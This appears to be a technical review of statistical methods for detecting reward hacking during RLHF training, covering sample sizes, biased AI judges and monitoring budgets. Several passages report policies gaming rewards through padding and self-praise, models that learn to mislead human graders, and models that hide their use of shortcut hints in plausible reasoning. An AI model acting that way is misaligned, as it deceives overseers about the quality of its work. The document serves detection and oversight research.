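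An e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so wealth cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that wealth will ever reach 20 units to at most 1 in 20. A team that raises an alarm at 20 units can therefore check after every gold judgment and stop whenever it likes, and the false-alarm probability will still be at most 5%.

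For example, the claim might be that the gold judge prefers the longer version in at least 60% of rewritten pairs. Each win for the shorter version multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and each win for the longer one multiplies it by 0.833. At a true rate of 60%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 1. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.02 per pair, so wealth reaches 20 units after roughly 150 pairs.

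A late change takes longer to detect, because the bettor loses money while the claim is true. After 500 pairs at a rate of 60%, a fall to 50% would take about 640 more pairs to detect. To avoid this, the team can divide the initial unit into 20 equal parts and start betting with a new part at each checkpoint. The part that starts at the change has to grow 400-fold, which takes about 290 pairs whenever the change comes.

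Reusing prompts can invalidate this guarantee too, since earlier results on a prompt help predict the next result on it. Li avoids the problem by drawing each item at random from the fixed set and testing a claim about the average over that set. A team could draw its monitoring prompts the same way, but comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints would be less precise.

The interval version is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to let the number of evaluation questions depend on how clear the results are. This suits a confirmation test at a single checkpoint, where the team can keep collecting gold judgments until the interval for the slope lies entirely above or below the smallest slope the team counts as a benefit.

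### Watching many features

A team that doesn't know which feature will cause trouble may watch 30 of them. If each feature has its own independent chart with one false alarm every 200 evaluations, the team will get a false alarm about every seven evaluations. Over a run with 20 evaluations, it would investigate about three features that had not changed.

A monitor can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported features that have not really changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a single set of tests by relaxing the threshold when many results are strong. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) adapts it to continuous monitoring. With K features and an error level α, the adapted procedure finds the largest r for which at least r features have evidence of at least K/(αr), then reports the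 r features with the strongest evidence. The evidence can come from a CUSUM that multiplies likelihood ratios.

They also prove that false-discovery control conflicts with the usual practice of rating alarms by their average time to a first false alarm. If that average is finite and nothing has changed, a team that waits for the first alarm will eventually get one, and everything reported at that point will be false. The false discovery rate is then 100%, however long the wait. They solve this by allowing the error to grow with the expected length of monitoring. For a run with at most H evaluations and a target rate of q, setting α = q/H keeps the false discovery rate below q no matter when the team stops.

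With 30 features, 20 evaluations and a target of 10%, α is 0.005. A single feature then needs evidence of 6,000, while three that change together need 2,000 each. At the average rate, one feature would reach 6,000 in four or five evaluations after a two-σ shift, but would take about 17 after a one-σ shift. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also use e-processes to control the false discovery rate at any stopping time without this allowance, but this approach is slower to detect late changes in long runs. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the same difficulty with another false-discovery method whose threshold rises over time.

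Watching fewer features lowers the alarm threshold. Proxy scores are easy to obtain, so a team can first drop the features that the proxy doesn't reward and that aren't becoming more common. Cutting the list from 30 features to five would let the alarm catch a one-σ shift three or four evaluations sooner. Dandapanthula and Ramdas don't require the remaining series to be independent, provided that the evidence for each one remains valid given the others, but alarms on length and on bullet points could both come from the same change in the policy's answers. To find out which feature had stopped helping, the team could estimate the gold slope for each with the other held fixed, or test each feature with separate rewrites.

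## How many gold judgments each test needs

A team that collects more gold judgments measures each checkpoint more precisely, so an alarm comes sooner. The calculations below are for one planned comparison of two checkpoints. They assume a 5% chance of reporting a change, in either direction, when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's *power*). Checking the data repeatedly requires more judgments. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that allowing for continuous testing increased the required sample by a factor of 2.15 on one benchmark.

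A test at the 5% level detects a change when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall below the threshold. For the estimate to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true change must be 2.80 standard errors, which is 0.84 above the threshold. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many judgments.

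### Correlations

The standard error of a correlation r depends on r itself, which makes two correlations awkward to compare. Fisher's transformation removes this dependence:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent responses, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the correlation. The difference between two checkpoints has twice the variance of a single z. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

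n = 3 + 15.7 / (z₁ − z₂)²

where 15.7 is 2 × 2.80², before rounding.

| Correlation falls from 0.30 to | Fall in z | Independent responses per checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3095 | 167 |
| 0.10 | 0.2092 | 362 |
| 0.20 | 0.1068 | 1,380 |

Detecting a one-third fall in the correlation takes eight times as many judgments as detecting its complete loss. A team with a few hundred judgments per checkpoint will therefore usually notice decoupling only when it is nearly complete.

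Confirming that the association has disappeared takes more gold judgments. If the late correlation is zero, the team needs about 783 gold-judged responses from the late checkpoint for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies below 0.10.

### Preference rates

For rewritten or feature-matched pairs, the number of decided pairs needed to tell a win rate p from 50% is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

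This gives 194 pairs for a win rate of 60% and 783 for 55%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% between two checkpoints takes about 388 pairs at each, because both rates are now uncertain.

Published calculations agree with these figures when they use the same power. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, needed about 114 observations to tell 65% from 50% with 90% power. At 80% power it would need 85. For 90% power, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, divides 2.63 by the square of the margin over 50%, which gives 263 judgments for a 60% win rate.

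Lee applied this rule to 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decided votes on LMSYS's Chatbot Arena. In six pairs the margin was 10 percentage points or less, and at the median margin among those six, a test would need about 506 votes. Neighbouring checkpoints of one policy are probably closer in quality than different models are, so a team that only asked people which checkpoint was better could easily need more.

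### Ties and noisy judgments

A tie gives no information about direction, so the number of pairs to collect is the number of decided pairs needed divided by the share of comparisons that are decided. If 40% of comparisons are ties, getting 194 decided pairs takes 324 comparisons. At the 95% tie rate in Naboulsi's pairs with identical citation counts, it would take more than 3,600. Lee found that ties are more common in close comparisons. A monitor may therefore get fewer decided pairs just as a feature stops mattering, so the number of pairs to collect is better based on the tie rate expected late in the run.

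Inconsistent grading weakens correlations. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in gold judgments that comes from real differences in quality and not from the judge's inconsistency. If the team measures the feature without error, as it can with length, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the gold judgments have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.23, and detecting its fall to zero takes 284 responses per checkpoint instead of the 167 needed with perfectly reliable judgments. Judging every response twice and averaging the scores would raise the reliability to 0.75 and reduce the number of responses to 226, but it would require 452 judgments. It is better to spend the money on new responses than on second judgments, unless responses cost more to generate than to judge.

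The test depends on a judge's reliability within prompts, which can be much lower than its published reliability. Suppose real quality accounts for 0.6 of the total variance, and two-thirds of that is between prompts. Within prompts, real quality then contributes 0.2 and noise contributes 0.4, so the reliability is one-third. The observed correlation drops to 0.17, and the requirement rises to 516.

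Random noise doesn't bias the within-prompt slope but makes it less precise. If a judge becomes less consistent during a run, the correlation will fall while the slope stays the same on average. Noise in paired judgments pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a perfect judge would prefer the longer version 60% of the time, a judge who picks the wrong version in 20% of pairs will prefer it 56% of the time. The test then needs 543 decided pairs instead of 194.

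Systematic errors are worse, because collecting more judgments only makes a biased result look more certain. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tests on raw AI-judge scores produce too many false positives. For many numeric measures of agreement, this risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people.

Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference* as the remedy. The AI judge scores every response, people score a random subset, and the analyst uses the subset to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it. When the subset is small relative to the whole, n human labels are as informative as up to n/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile only if ρ² is at least 0.4. At that minimum, 100 human labels are equivalent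 to at most 167. Arawjo's software reports no result with fewer than 15 labels.

### Several responses to each prompt

Whether repeated responses to a prompt help depends on what the team is estimating. For a mean or a win rate, they cost precision because responses to the same prompt tend to get similar results. The required sample grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

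Here m is the number of judgments per prompt, and the ICC (intra-cluster correlation) measures how alike judgments on the same prompt are. With eight rewritten pairs per prompt and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, so the number of pairs needed rises from 194 to 466.

The adjustment can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without clustering on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test contained only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a broader finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A team that used those standard errors for planning would need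 roughly three to six times as many judgments as it expected.

Topics can form clusters too. Kotawala calculated that separating two models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, would take 432 questions if the questions were independent. The gap between the models came mainly from certain subjects, and accounting for that raised the number to 13,621. A feature that stops helping on coding questions but still helps elsewhere would likewise raise the number of gold judgments a monitor needs.

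Collecting several responses per prompt helps when estimating a within-prompt slope or correlation, because the team can then remove differences between prompts. Suppose half the variance in both the feature and quality is between prompts, and these between-prompt parts are unrelated. A within-prompt correlation of 0.30 then appears as 0.15 in a sample with one response per prompt, and detecting its loss in such a sample takes 691 responses per checkpoint.

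The subtraction uses up one response's worth of information per prompt. To match the information in 167 independent responses, a test needs 24 prompts and 192 judgments with eight responses per prompt, or 166 prompts and 332 judgments with two.

These numbers assume that the feature helps equally on every prompt. If the slope averages 0.30 but has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, a comparison using two separate sets of 24 prompts has a power of only about 55%. The most efficient number of responses per prompt is then roughly

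m = 1 + (SD of other variation in quality) / (SD of feature × SD of slopes across prompts)

which comes to four or five here. Using more prompts also makes the standard errors more trustworthy. Arawjo's simulations led him to warn against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100 items, and a bootstrap over 24 prompts has only 24 items to resample.

### The same prompts at both checkpoints

Reusing prompts removes whatever they contribute equally to both checkpoints. Miller gives a sample-size formula for this paired design:

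n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of prompts, δ is the change in mean score to be detected, and ω² is the variance of the true change across prompts. The σ² terms are each checkpoint's variance in score between responses to the same prompt, and K is the number of responses sampled per prompt. Only differences in prompt difficulty cancel, because each checkpoint generates new responses and the variation among them remains.

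In Miller's example, increasing K, the number of responses per question, from 1 to 10 on 198 questions reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 to 7.5 percentage points, but takes ten times as many judgments. Using the same number of judgments on 1,980 questions with one response each would reduce the difference to about 4.2 points. When gold judgments are the main expense, a team measuring mean quality should add prompts before adding responses per prompt.

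For win rates, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by an amount that depends on how strongly results on the same prompt correlate between checkpoints. With a correlation of 0.3, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 270 prompts instead of 388. Kotawala found that pairing cut the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between models. He attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's formula is paired.

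He also describes an easy mistake in adjusting for pairing, which is to take the number that some power calculators return for one of two independent groups and multiply it by one minus the correlation. To tell 65% from 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 prompts, but the correct number is 1,028.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An unpaired analysis could not separate the runs. Pairing by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Reaching 3.5 without the averaging would have taken about four times as many tasks.

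Wang found that variation among a model's own answers usually exceeds the remaining variation among questions, but his data came only from tests with right and wrong answers. Averaging over checkpoints would also make it harder to tell when a change happened, so it is better for comparing early and late stages of training than for flagging a change as it happens.

A team with more than two checkpoints can analyse them together by treating each checkpoint as a model in the regression from Mandujano Reyes (2026), *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. The regression has a separate mean for each model and a random effect for each question or group of questions. With two models, it gives the same results as Miller's paired and clustered formulas.

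### A feature that hardly varies

The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the feature's standard deviation, so if the standard deviation halves late in a run, the same precision requires four times as many judgments.

In Sahoo and Shenk's legal run, the 95% interval for mean length on the same 320 questions narrowed from ±6.7 words before training to ±2.6 after it, as responses clustered at the token limit. The standard deviation must therefore have fallen from about 61 words to 24. Measuring the slope of quality on length to the same precision after training would take 6.6 times as many judgments, and the result would depend heavily on the few responses that ended early.

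Testing the correlation instead would make the result sensitive to range restriction. If the feature's spread falls to 0.4 of its starting value and the slope doesn't change, a correlation of 0.30 drops to 0.12. A test with 467 responses per checkpoint would then have an 80% chance of detecting a significant fall.

### Which test is cheapest, and when

The tests are easiest to compare when they are applied to the same loss of value. Suppose length and gold judgments each have a within-prompt standard deviation of 1 at the starting checkpoint, and the judge's inconsistency accounts for 0.4 of the variance in the judgments. The gold slope starts at 0.30 and later falls to zero. Soon after this decoupling, average length has grown by another half a standard deviation and its spread is unchanged. Late in the run, average length has grown by two standard deviations since decoupling, and its spread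 has shrunk to 0.4.

| Test | Judgments per checkpoint soon after decoupling | Judgments per checkpoint late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within-prompt slope, eight responses per prompt | 184 | 664 |
| Rewritten pairs, length changed by one SD | 223 | 223 |
| Rewritten pairs, length changed by two SDs | 59 | 59 |
| Rescaled proxy–gold gap | 785 | 50 |
| Feature-matched pairs | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |

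The row for the gap assumes that the team already knows how much quality normally accompanies a unit of proxy reward. It also assumes that each checkpoint answers the same prompts once, and that the true change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Feature-matched pairs cannot detect the loss because both responses in a pair have the same length.

Early in a run, rewritten pairs with large edits require the fewest gold judgments to test one suspected feature. But the same 184 judgments of ordinary responses can provide a slope for every feature the team has measured, so the slope test requires fewer judgments in total when there are four or more suspected features. Large edits are also more likely to change the content, and a judge has to read two texts for each pair.

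Late in the run, the gap needs the fewest judgments because the extra length has had time to raise the reward without raising quality. The gap still doesn't show which feature is responsible, though. Rewritten pairs are the best follow-up because the editor creates the variation in length that the policy no longer provides. It therefore makes sense to track slopes while responses still vary, rely more on the gap later, and then use rewritten pairs to check the suspected feature.

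### What published studies could have detected

The table applies the same formulas to some of the studies of training runs. It gives the smallest fall that could be detected 80% of the time with each study's sample, treating the two checkpoints as independent samples.

| Study | Responses scored for quality at each checkpoint | Smallest detectable fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sahoo and Shenk, early checkpoints | 84 questions, one response each | Accuracy from 50% to 29% |
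| Sahoo and Shenk, before and after training | 320 questions, one response each | Accuracy from 50% to 39% |
| Ye and Benton | 50 prompts, 16 responses each | Within-prompt correlation from 0.30 to 0.16 |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | 500 prompts, three responses each | Within-prompt correlation from 0.30 to 0.18 |

On the 84 questions, Sahoo and Shenk's policy got 42 right at step 15, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45. The drop from step 15 to step 30 is 0.8 standard errors and could easily be noise. The drop from step 15 to step 45 is 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a decline but not of when it began. With one response per question, these data can't provide a within-prompt slope. Even a pooled correlation would have had to start at 0.41 or higher for a fall to zero to be detectable.

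The 320 questions were far more than enough to establish the final collapse, since 141 answers went from right to wrong between the two evaluations and only four went from wrong to right. But only about 35 late responses contained an answer, so the comparison of accuracy among answered questions could reliably detect only a drop of about 24 percentage points or more.

Two studies, one by Ye and Benton and the other by Wang, Du and colleagues, had enough data to detect a partial loss of correlation. Both used models for the gold judgments, which let them collect 800 or more per checkpoint. Samples this large reduce random error but do not correct for bias in the gold model.

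Even 1,000 questions can be too few to detect a small decline in mean quality. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 in their medical run, where the gold score fell from a peak of 31.2% to a later average of 28.2%. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an unpaired comparison of two checkpoints could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points or more. Pairing with a correlation of 0.5 would lower that threshold to 2.7 points. Without pairing, they would therefore have needed to average over many late checkpoints, as they did, to detect the 3-point decline reliably.

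The fixed-step monitors that Wang and colleagues tested on CHERRL read three responses at each of 16 steps. Fisher's formula gives no standard error for three responses, because n − 3 is zero. Two samples of that size also couldn't show that a feature had become more common, because an exact test would give a p-value of 0.10 even if none of the three early responses had the feature and all three late ones did. If a feature is in 20% of responses, a sample of three misses it about half the time.

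Pooling the first eight steps and the last eight would have given 24 responses in each group, enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 45%. The monitors were therefore weak partly because they tested each step separately. Detecting that rise would need no gold judgments, but it would show only that the feature had become more common.

Wang and colleagues also had five of the researchers label 120 responses for how visible the planted feature was, without knowing which step each came from. All five gave the same label to 85 of the responses, and at least three agreed on every one. This is good evidence that people can recognise the features consistently, but much weaker evidence about the onset dates, because the sample contained only ten responses from each of three periods in each of four runs. Having five people label each response makes the labels more reliable but doesn't enlarge the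 sample. With ten responses from each period, a feature would have to go from about 10% of responses to nearly 70% for the change to be reliably detectable.

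## Where gold judgments come from and how to spread them over a run

Those sample sizes are valid only if the gold judge doesn't favour the features under test, and that depends on where the judgments come from.

| Source | Cost of one judgment | Delay | Errors it may share with the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | High | Days, if they are available | Mistakes they have no time to find |
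| Crowd raters | Moderate | Hours to days | Favouring length and confidence, as the people who labelled the reward model's data may have done |
| Stronger AI judge | A few cents | Minutes | Favouring length, style or flattery |
| Checkable answers | Almost nothing once the answers exist | Seconds | Few on correctness, but the check ignores padding and tone |
| Held-out benchmark | Depends on its scorer | Minutes to hours | Those of its scorer, on tasks that may differ from the training prompts |

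Human judgments are hard to keep consistent over a long run. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that disagreement between annotators limits reproducibility when evaluation has to run continuously during training. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade answers to executive decision tasks, warns that a second group of experts would produce different numbers and that an organisation loses access to the first group over time. To check for drift in the grading, the team can mix stored responses from the starting checkpoint into every later batch without telling the graders.

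An AI judge is easier to keep fixed, but the team has to freeze its prompt as well as the model. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, measured accuracy on the NExT-QA benchmark rose by 26.8 points, even though the answers being judged were the same and agreement with people did not improve. A team that kept updating the examples with recent high-scoring answers could hide a decline in answer quality this way. If the team has to replace the judge model, pairwise verdicts should change less than absolute scores, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

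### How a shared bias hides decoupling

Suppose the gold judge adds 0.08 to the grade for every extra 100 tokens, regardless of quality. The measured gold slope is then the true slope plus 0.08. When the true slope falls from +0.20 to zero, the measured slope falls from +0.28 to +0.08, and the team concludes that length still helps.

A test for a *change* in the slope would still work, because a constant bias cancels out of the difference. But the bias remains in the mean gold judgment. If every extra 100 tokens lowers true quality by 0.08, this judge's average stays flat while the answers get longer and worse.

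AI judges differ in whether they prefer expanded or concise answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured this preference in five models, on a scale where zero is neutral. Three favoured expanded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude slightly favoured concise answers at −0.12. A team could therefore use two gold judges with opposite preferences. The true slope should lie between their two estimates, and if only one estimate has reached zero, the team needs experts to determine whether the true slope has.

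*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone cannot separate an item's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented, so looking at more of the judge's ordinary verdicts won't reveal its bias. The paper proposes collecting a few trusted labels or showing the judge the same item in different forms. Rewritten pairs can do both. If experts agree that a padded copy is no better than the original, any preference the AI judge has for the copy is bias.

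CHERRL may contain a real example. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored nearly ten points lower on IFBench than the policy trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the no-bonus policy and 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge is biased toward the same patterns as the training judge.

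The other runs only partly support this explanation. The policy that learned self-praise on HealthBench scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, against 10.6 for its unbiased counterpart, so the Arena-Hard judge doesn't reliably reward self-praise. Arena-Hard also uses different questions, and a policy may praise itself less when answering them. Deleting the self-praise from the Arena-Hard answers and judging them again would help show which explanation is right. Either way, a team relying on Arena-Hard during the VerInstruct run would have seen no sign of a problem.

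High agreement with people does not rule out this kind of failure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that is right about 85% of responses can still give an average score 15 percentage points too high or too low if all its errors go the same way. The direction can also differ between models, so two checkpoints of equal quality could appear up to 30 points apart.

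A judge can also produce a false alarm when the policy becomes more accurate than the judge. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, of which 80 are right. A policy that gives the same answers scores 100. If the policy then learns to answer ten more questions correctly, the judge marks those ten as wrong, so the score falls to 90 while true accuracy rises from 80 to 90. On a plot of proxy reward and gold score, this fall would look like decoupling.

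### When the policy learns to convince the graders

Training a model can itself make human graders less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models trained on human feedback got better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct throughout a run. At first, raters accept 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. Later, the wrong answers become more persuasive, and raters accept 50% of them. The overall acceptance rate rises to 70%, even though accuracy hasn't improved. If longer answers are more persuasive, the gold slope for length will also stay positive.

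More recent evidence suggests that strong AI graders have the same weakness. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding problems whose prompts contained a hint that offered a shortcut. The models learned to use the hint while writing plausible reasoning that didn't mention it. To test whether a model relied on the hint, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem.

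They also sorted the responses into two groups and had GPT-5.3 inspect the 16 most typical members of each. In the more honest group at step 150, GPT-5.3 classed all 16 as honest, but the wrong-hint test classed 54.8% of the group as honest. The most typical members may have been more honest than the rest, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, the researchers conclude that GPT-5.3 tends to overestimate honesty.

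The wrong-hint test is harder to game because it depends on what the model does, not how its answer reads. Where a task allows such a test, even a few dozen results would help check gold judgments made by reading answers.

### Combining a few gold judgments with many cheap scores

Prediction-powered inference, the method that Arawjo recommends, lets a biased judge save gold judgments. If a random sample of n responses from one checkpoint has both gold judgments and cheap scores, and N other responses have only cheap scores, the estimate of mean gold quality is

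estimate = mean gold, graded sample + λ × (mean cheap score, other responses − mean cheap score, graded sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the random sample was better or worse than the rest. If the cheap judge's scores are too high by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels. The weight λ sets how much the cheap scores count.

Suppose 100 graded responses have a mean gold judgment of 6.20 and a mean cheap score of 7.50, while another 900 have a mean cheap score of 7.10. The graded sample was probably a little better than average. With λ = 0.63, the estimate is 6.20 + 0.63 × (7.10 − 7.50) = 5.95.

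Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance at the best value of λ, which works out as

variance = (variance of gold / n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between cheap scores and gold judgments. If ρ is 0.7, even an unlimited supply of cheap scores is equivalent to having only 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96 times as many gold judgments. With 900 cheap scores and 100 gold judgments, the factor is 1.79.

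Real judges often do worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that they agreed 68.34% of the time. If wins are evenly balanced, the correlation is about 0.37, and adding the judge's verdicts makes 100 human labels as informative as at most 116 human labels alone. Single human votes are noisy, so the correlation with careful expert grades might be higher.

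The original method sets λ = 1, which can make the estimate less precise than one based on gold judgments alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the judge's scores is more than twice their covariance with gold. If the judge's scores and the gold judgments have the same variance, it happens whenever their correlation ρ is below 0.5. At ρ = 0.37, the variance of the estimate would be 26% higher than without the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced the tuned version, in which λ shrinks to zero when the judge's scores are useless.

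Dorner and colleagues found a tighter limit for right-or-wrong scores. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of gold judgments needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and came only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit is likely to affect monitoring late in training, when the policy may have become as accurate as the judge.

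Chen, Guo and Li show that when two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, the correlation that matters is between the changes in the proxy and gold scores, which can be much lower than the correlation at either checkpoint. Suppose half the variance in each score comes from differences between prompts, where the correlation is 0.9, and half from differences between responses to the same prompt, where it is 0.5. The overall correlation is then 0.7. Comparing changes on the same prompts cancels the differences between prompts, which leaves a correlation of 0.5 and a gain of at most 1.33.

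The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues also works for regression coefficients, so a team can apply it directly to the gold slope. In effect, it takes the cheap judge's slope in the other responses, subtracts the cheap judge's slope in the graded sample, multiplies the difference by λ, and adds the result to the gold slope in the graded sample. If the cheap judge overvalues length equally in both sets of responses, the bias cancels. The gain again depends mainly on how well the cheap and gold scores agree within prompts.

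### Why the correction has to be fresh

All of this requires the graded and ungraded responses to come from the same distribution. A correction from step 0 therefore applies only to responses like those at step 0, and training changes the responses in ways that raise their scores.

Suppose true quality stays at 6.0 throughout a run. At the start, the cheap judge's average is 6.5, so the team subtracts 0.5. By step 300 the policy has learned to praise its own answers, and the judge's average is 7.5. Subtracting the old 0.5 gives 7.0, so the team sees a one-point improvement that never happened. A new graded sample would show that the judge now scores 1.5 points too high.

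Reusing an old λ is less dangerous because the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, provided that the graded sample is new, though it may be less precise. If the best λ was 0.7 at the start and the correlation has since fallen to 0.2, keeping the old value makes the variance about 21% higher than gold judgments alone would give. With an updated λ, the proxy scores reduce the variance, but by only 4%.

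The graded sample also has to be random. If the team grades only the responses that look most suspicious, the average grade will be a poor estimate of the checkpoint's overall quality. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer versions allow it to. A simple solution is to collect more judgments when a warning appears, but still choose the responses at random.

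### Warnings that need few or no gold judgments

The first kind of warning is based on unusual responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping what predicts human preferences and discarding the rest. They found that responses showing reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space.

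The researchers measure the distance in a way that accounts for how the starting responses vary. The squared distance is large if a response is extreme on one of the numbers or combines numbers that rarely occur together. If the starting responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. With two numbers per response, for example, 1% of starting responses would have a squared distance above 9.21. The researchers flag every response beyond the 1% threshold and track the share flagged during training.

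If nothing has changed and the assumptions hold, a checkpoint with 400 responses should have about four flags. Twelve or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 checkpoints. The researchers remove extreme responses before estimating the normal range, which could raise the flag rate, so the team should measure that rate on fresh responses from the starting policy.

Miao and colleagues tested the pattern on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs that used a standard reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge which responses counted as hacked, based on signs such as excessive caution and repetition, so the test shares any blind spots GPT-4 has.

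The warning responds to novelty, so a policy that learned a better way of answering could also set it off. A missed warning is more worrying for a feature such as length. If the starting policy already writes some 600-token answers, a policy that writes only answers of that length may produce no outliers. The outlier pattern also doesn't appear reliably inside standard reward models, so the team has to train an InfoRM model, though they needn't use it for anything except monitoring.

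Wang, Pham and colleagues instead calculate how the policy's weights would have to change to make each response more likely. They compress the result into 1,024 numbers, which they call a *gradient fingerprint*. An algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and an inspector looks at 16 responses from each to decide which group's responses exploit a shortcut.

On logical-reasoning questions, this method had an F1 score of around 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can answer, and 40% for an AI monitor that read the reasoning. On coding problems, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. The fingerprints were also effective early in the maths run, when exploitation was less common. They became less accurate once more than 90% of responses exploited the shortcut, because the algorithm tends to make groups of similar size.

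These tests all used tasks with checkable answers, and the hacked and honest responses did not clearly differ in length, so the tests don't show whether fingerprints would separate padding from useful detail. The algorithm will find two groups even in a healthy checkpoint, so preventing false alarms depends on the 32 inspections. The researchers report 2.82 minutes per response, so fingerprinting 100 responses would take 4.7 hours.

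Scores the team already has can provide a third kind of warning. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, trained small GPT-2-scale policies and compared answers to the same prompt at neighbouring checkpoints. In the most aggressive runs, two AI judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.38% of comparisons. A statistical model used measurements from the earlier checkpoint, including both judges' scores, to predict where the reward would rise while the main judge's score fell.

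About one in six of the model's warnings was correct, and it caught 79% of the cases. That is poor for an alarm but could be useful for deciding what to grade. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 180 of 576 test comparisons and caught about 30 of the 38 cases. Grading 180 comparisons at random would have found about 12. Some of this success may come from *regression to the mean*. An answer that got a high score by luck will probably score lower next time, and the model had the earlier score as an input. The same prompts could also appear in both the training and test data.

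### A budget for 20 checkpoints

This example uses a run with 20 evaluated checkpoints, the first of which is the starting policy. As in the earlier comparison of tests, the within-prompt gold slope for length falls from 0.30 to zero while the spread of lengths stays the same. We also assume that length helps equally on every prompt.

The team logs features and proxy scores at every training step, which requires no gold judgments. It collects gold judgments in four stages. The cost estimates assume that a grader takes five minutes per response and costs $60 an hour, or $5 per judgment. A pair of responses takes twice as long.

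| Stage | Gold judgments | Grader hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint: 125 prompts, four responses each | 500 | 42 | $2,500 |
| Each of 19 later checkpoints: 25 prompts, four responses each | 1,900 | 158 | $9,500 |
| After a warning: 125 prompts, four responses each | 500 | 42 | $2,500 |
| Final confirmation: 150 rewritten pairs from each of two checkpoints | 300 | 50 | $3,000 |
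| Total | 3,200 | 292 | $17,500 |

The team issues a warning when the slope is two standard errors (about 0.24) below its starting value. If the slope falls to zero, there is a 69% chance of a warning at the next checkpoint. About a third of runs in which the slope doesn't change will have a false warning. A jump in outliers or growing disagreement between judges can also trigger the extra grading.

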